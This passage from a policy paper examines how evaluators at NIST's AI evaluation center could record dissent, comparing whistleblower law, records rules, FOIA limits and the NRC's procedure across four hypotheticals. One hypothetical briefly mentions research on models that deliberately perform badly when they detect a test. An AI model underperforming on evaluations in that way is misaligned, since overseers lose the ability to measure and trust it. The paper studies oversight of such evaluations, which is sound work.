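If the order came from the White House, neither policy would apply to the person who gave it. The evaluator could file only against the NIST manager who carried it out, perhaps reluctantly. NOAA's policy had the same gap after Hurricane Dorian, when it did not cover officials elsewhere in the Commerce Department. CAISI's informal reporting line makes the gap more serious.

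The complaint would create a file, and the integrity officer would count the case in an annual report, which NIST's leaders may not edit in substance. The report may also include an anonymous summary. If the evaluator reasonably believed that the deletion endangered the public, telling the inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel would be a protected disclosure.

Dissent is harder if the appointee gives a security reason for withholding the finding, since describing how a model helps with a nerve agent could itself help someone make one. If the government has classified the finding, Executive Order 13526 lets an employee with authorized access challenge the classification. The agency should give a first written answer within 60 days, and after 120 days without one the employee can take the challenge to an interagency panel. This procedure lets employees dissent formally, but only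 about whether the finding should be secret. It doesn't help if the appointee simply withholds an unclassified report.

### Hypothetical 3: work on a risk stops

If CAISI ended a project on whether models deliberately perform badly when they detect a test, and moved the staff to evaluating Chinese models, evaluators who thought this was a serious mistake would have almost no formal way to object. NIST's leaders and appointees are allowed to set research priorities, and the law does not protect disagreement with a lawful policy. Managers could also cite the center's focus on "demonstrable risks" to justify dropping anything speculative.

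The evaluators have stronger grounds to object if they already have results, because leaders are not allowed to use their power over priorities to suppress findings. The evaluators should therefore write up what they have before the project closes, even if it is incomplete. Without results, they would need evidence that managers stopped the work because they feared what it would show.

Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cites reports that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in its evaluations of Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study the subject and publish "as appropriate", which leaves room for a lawful decision not to publish. Khanna asked the commerce secretary for the reasons. Congress is probably the best audience for objections to such a decision, since it can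 ask about priorities without first proving that anyone broke a rule.

### Hypothetical 4: a release creates a specific danger

Days before a company releases a model, an evaluator finds that the model can reliably break into the control software of a common type of water treatment plant despite the company's safeguards. The evaluator's managers pass the result on but decline to warn anyone else.

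Whistleblower law is most useful in this case because the harm is serious, likely and imminent, which gives the evaluator a good claim to be reporting a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The evaluator should report it to the inspector general or the Special Counsel rather than to a newspaper, since an interview might reveal classified material or company secrets.

The law might not protect an evaluator who reports a danger that comes from a private company. In *Aviles v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2015), a federal appeals court held that it did not protect a tax official who had reported wrongdoing by a private company with no government involvement, and a court might extend that reasoning to a dangerous product. The evaluator would be safer reporting that the government knew of the danger and failed to act.

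Nobody at NIST could stop the release, but the company could postpone it or another part of the government could intervene. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Less than three weeks later, the Commerce Department cleared the way for their return (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

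If the Special Counsel finds a substantial likelihood of danger, the agency head must investigate and normally report within 60 days. The model could be in use throughout that time. If the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone could have kept a copy, and the agency could not recall those copies whatever its investigation found.

| Hypothetical | Route | Who decides | Record | Where it fails |
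|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test understates abilities | Technical review, supervisor, advice from the integrity officer | Manager responsible for the report | Review comments or a memo | Nobody must answer |
| Appointee removes a finding | Integrity complaint, or a protected disclosure if it endangers the public | NIST, the Commerce Department, an outside body or the inspector general | Complaint file and a count in the annual report | White House officials, security reasons, quiet delay |
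| Work on a risk stops | Objection to managers, or Congress | CAISI and NIST leaders | A memo and any results so far | Leaders may set priorities |
| Release creates a specific danger | Protected disclosure | Inspector general or Special Counsel, but neither controls the release | Investigation file, perhaps a report by the agency head | Too slow, and the danger comes from a private company |

### Comments, names and memos

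Disputes over test attempts are likely to be the most common kind, and the evaluator has to rely on informal means to raise them. Technical review is the obvious place to start, because comments there reach the people who can still change the text. A specific comment, such as "report the result for ten attempts beside the result for one", is harder to dismiss than a complaint that the test is weak.

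An evaluator who loses a technical dispute over a report can ask to be removed from its list of authors. NIST's order supports such a request because it requires staff to represent their contributions fairly and not to accept unwarranted credit. But readers can't tell from a missing name why it is missing, which is also a weakness of the NRC's sign-off list. If the report is published only in the center's name, there is no individual name to remove.

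An evaluator at NIST has a better chance of putting dissent on record by sending a memo. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep records that document their decisions and activities, in any format, and to destroy them only under schedules that the National Archives has approved. Under the Archives' rules, even a working paper can count as a record if staff circulated it for comment or action and it adds to an understanding of how the agency reached a decision. A note that the evaluator never sends probably doesn't count as a record.

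The memo should therefore go to the manager who will make the decision, with a copy in the evaluation's official file. It should give the date and version of the model, the disputed figure, the evaluator's alternative and the evidence for it, and what could go wrong if the evaluator is right. One page would be enough for the hacking test. The evaluator shouldn't take a copy home if it contains classified material or company data.

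A dissent memo creates evidence of what CAISI knew and when, which could matter a great deal after an accident. But it doesn't oblige anyone to reply. A manager can file it unread, and the National Archives' records schedule may allow the agency to destroy it after some years.

### What outsiders would see

Someone who requested that memo under the Freedom of Information Act would meet at least three obstacles. One is the deliberative process privilege, which lets agencies withhold internal advice that came before a decision. In *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court let wildlife agencies withhold draft scientific opinions concluding that a proposed rule on power plants' cooling water would endanger protected species. The drafts were the specialists' last word on that proposal, but the agencies had never adopted them as final. A memo from an evaluator who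 was overruled would be much like those drafts.

The deliberative process privilege generally does not cover facts that the agency can separate from the advice. An evaluator who wants the public to see the evidence could therefore put the test results on a separate page from the argument.

Even the results page may stay secret. The government can withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and supplied under a promise of confidentiality, and unpublished details of a model are likely to qualify. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority. A separate exemption covers classified findings, and the process under Executive Order 14409 will probably lead to more results being classified.

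A dissent about one evaluation would be at least as hard to get as the rules for reviewing models, which the administration has been reluctant to disclose. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right had asked the administration to publish its voluntary framework, which it had previewed to selected technology companies. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) sought the rules under the Freedom of Information Act, and its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* argues that the public should not have to trust the government's good faith. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but a White House office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

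Congress can request documents that the public cannot get, but it has to know they exist. Members could ask the NRC for every differing professional opinion on a subject because the agency numbers each one, but CAISI has no comparable list of dissents.

### Review times and release dates

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Suppose an evaluator had objected that day to CAISI's plan for testing it. The table shows when each procedure would have finished if it had taken the full time allowed.

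| Procedure | Time allowed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion, 2026 goals | 11 to 21 business days | July 2 to July 17 |
| Commerce Department integrity complaint | 171 calendar days | December 4 |
| NRC differing professional opinion, 2023 goals | 135 business days | December 31 |

By the time Moonshot released Kimi K3 in late July, attention had moved to that newer model. The objection would have been answered before then only under the NRC's new goals. The Commerce Department's timetable covers misconduct and other violations, so it would not have applied to this objection anyway.

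A late answer would still have some value. CAISI will probably reuse a test on the next model, so a ruling in December about the number of attempts could improve every later evaluation. But a disagreement about one model's release needs an answer in days.

### What an NRC-style procedure would need

The NRC's rules would need changes to work at CAISI. The NRC reviews an established position in a signed document, whereas CAISI may give its most important results to a company or another agency without publishing anything. A dissent procedure at CAISI should therefore cover any written finding that leaves the center and any draft about to leave it. It should be open to any employee or associate who worked on the evaluation or has the expertise to check it.

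An evaluator who objects to a draft should get a written answer quickly, perhaps within two or three working days. If the report is due sooner, it should go out with a sentence noting the disagreement. Answering objections to finished findings, or to a method that CAISI uses repeatedly, could take three or four weeks.

Reviewers are harder to find, because almost everyone in a center this small who understands a hacking test may have helped design it. NIST could keep a list of specialists from its own other laboratories and the Energy Department's who already have security clearances and confidentiality agreements. Two of them could review a dispute and advise a career official outside CAISI. The acting director should not decide the dispute, particularly while also running NIST.

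Repeating a test can be fairly cheap in AI evaluation, which is an advantage over reactor safety. The reviewers in the first hypothetical could run the 50 tasks again with ten attempts each and publish both results. To make this possible, CAISI's agreements would have to guarantee access to the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, for some weeks after the first test. Otherwise the company could update the model, and the reviewers could no longer retest the version in dispute.

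The official should answer in writing and respond to the reviewers' main points, which the NRC does not strictly require. Everyone who received the original finding should get the answer too. CAISI should number each dissent, keep the file for as long as it keeps the evaluation, and publish a yearly count with the outcomes. Where possible, it should also publish a short unclassified summary after a fixed delay.

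NIST could do most of this with its own directive, but a later director could withdraw it just as easily. The U.S. Senate (2026) letter on access to AI models argues that a rigorous and predictable evaluation process requires a law. If Congress writes one, it could include a few sentences on dissent, which would be much harder to remove than a NIST directive.

### The case against

Delay is probably the weakest objection to a dissent procedure, though it is the most familiar. A differing professional opinion at the NRC does not suspend the disputed position, and a dissent at CAISI need not suspend a report. CAISI cannot delay a model's release in any case. The procedure would take staff time, which matters in a unit with $10 million a year, but filings are rare even at the NRC, which is far larger.

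The risk of leaks is a better reason for caution. Companies voluntarily let CAISI test their models, often before release, and each additional person who reads a dissent could disclose a weakness or a trade secret. One bad leak might lead a company to stop cooperating, and CAISI could then no longer evaluate its models. Using reviewers who already have clearance and keeping the test data where it is would each reduce the risk but not remove it, and some companies might reasonably insist on approving the reviewers' access.

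People could also use the procedure strategically. AI researchers move between government and a few competing companies, so an evaluator might have friends at a rival of the company under test, or still own shares in it. Others might file mainly to create a document for Congress to request. The objections to Christiano and the removal of Burns show how readily people in this field suspect one another's motives. Filers and reviewers should disclose their financial interests, but reviewers should then judge the evidence rather than the motive, as NRC panels are supposed to do. For example, they should check whether ten attempts really do raise the score from 10 to 45, whoever reported it.

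The remaining objection, that NIST does not regulate, is a good argument for a lighter procedure than the NRC's, with no second appeal or three-person panel, but a less convincing one for having no procedure. An error in an NRC calculation can leave a reactor without cooling, while a company is free to ignore a CAISI report. Still, federal buyers and officials deciding on export controls may rely on CAISI's results. A company can usually contest an NRC decision before the agency's judges, but nobody has a comparable way to contest a CAISI finding that a model is safe. The evaluator who ran the test may therefore be the only person in a position to object.
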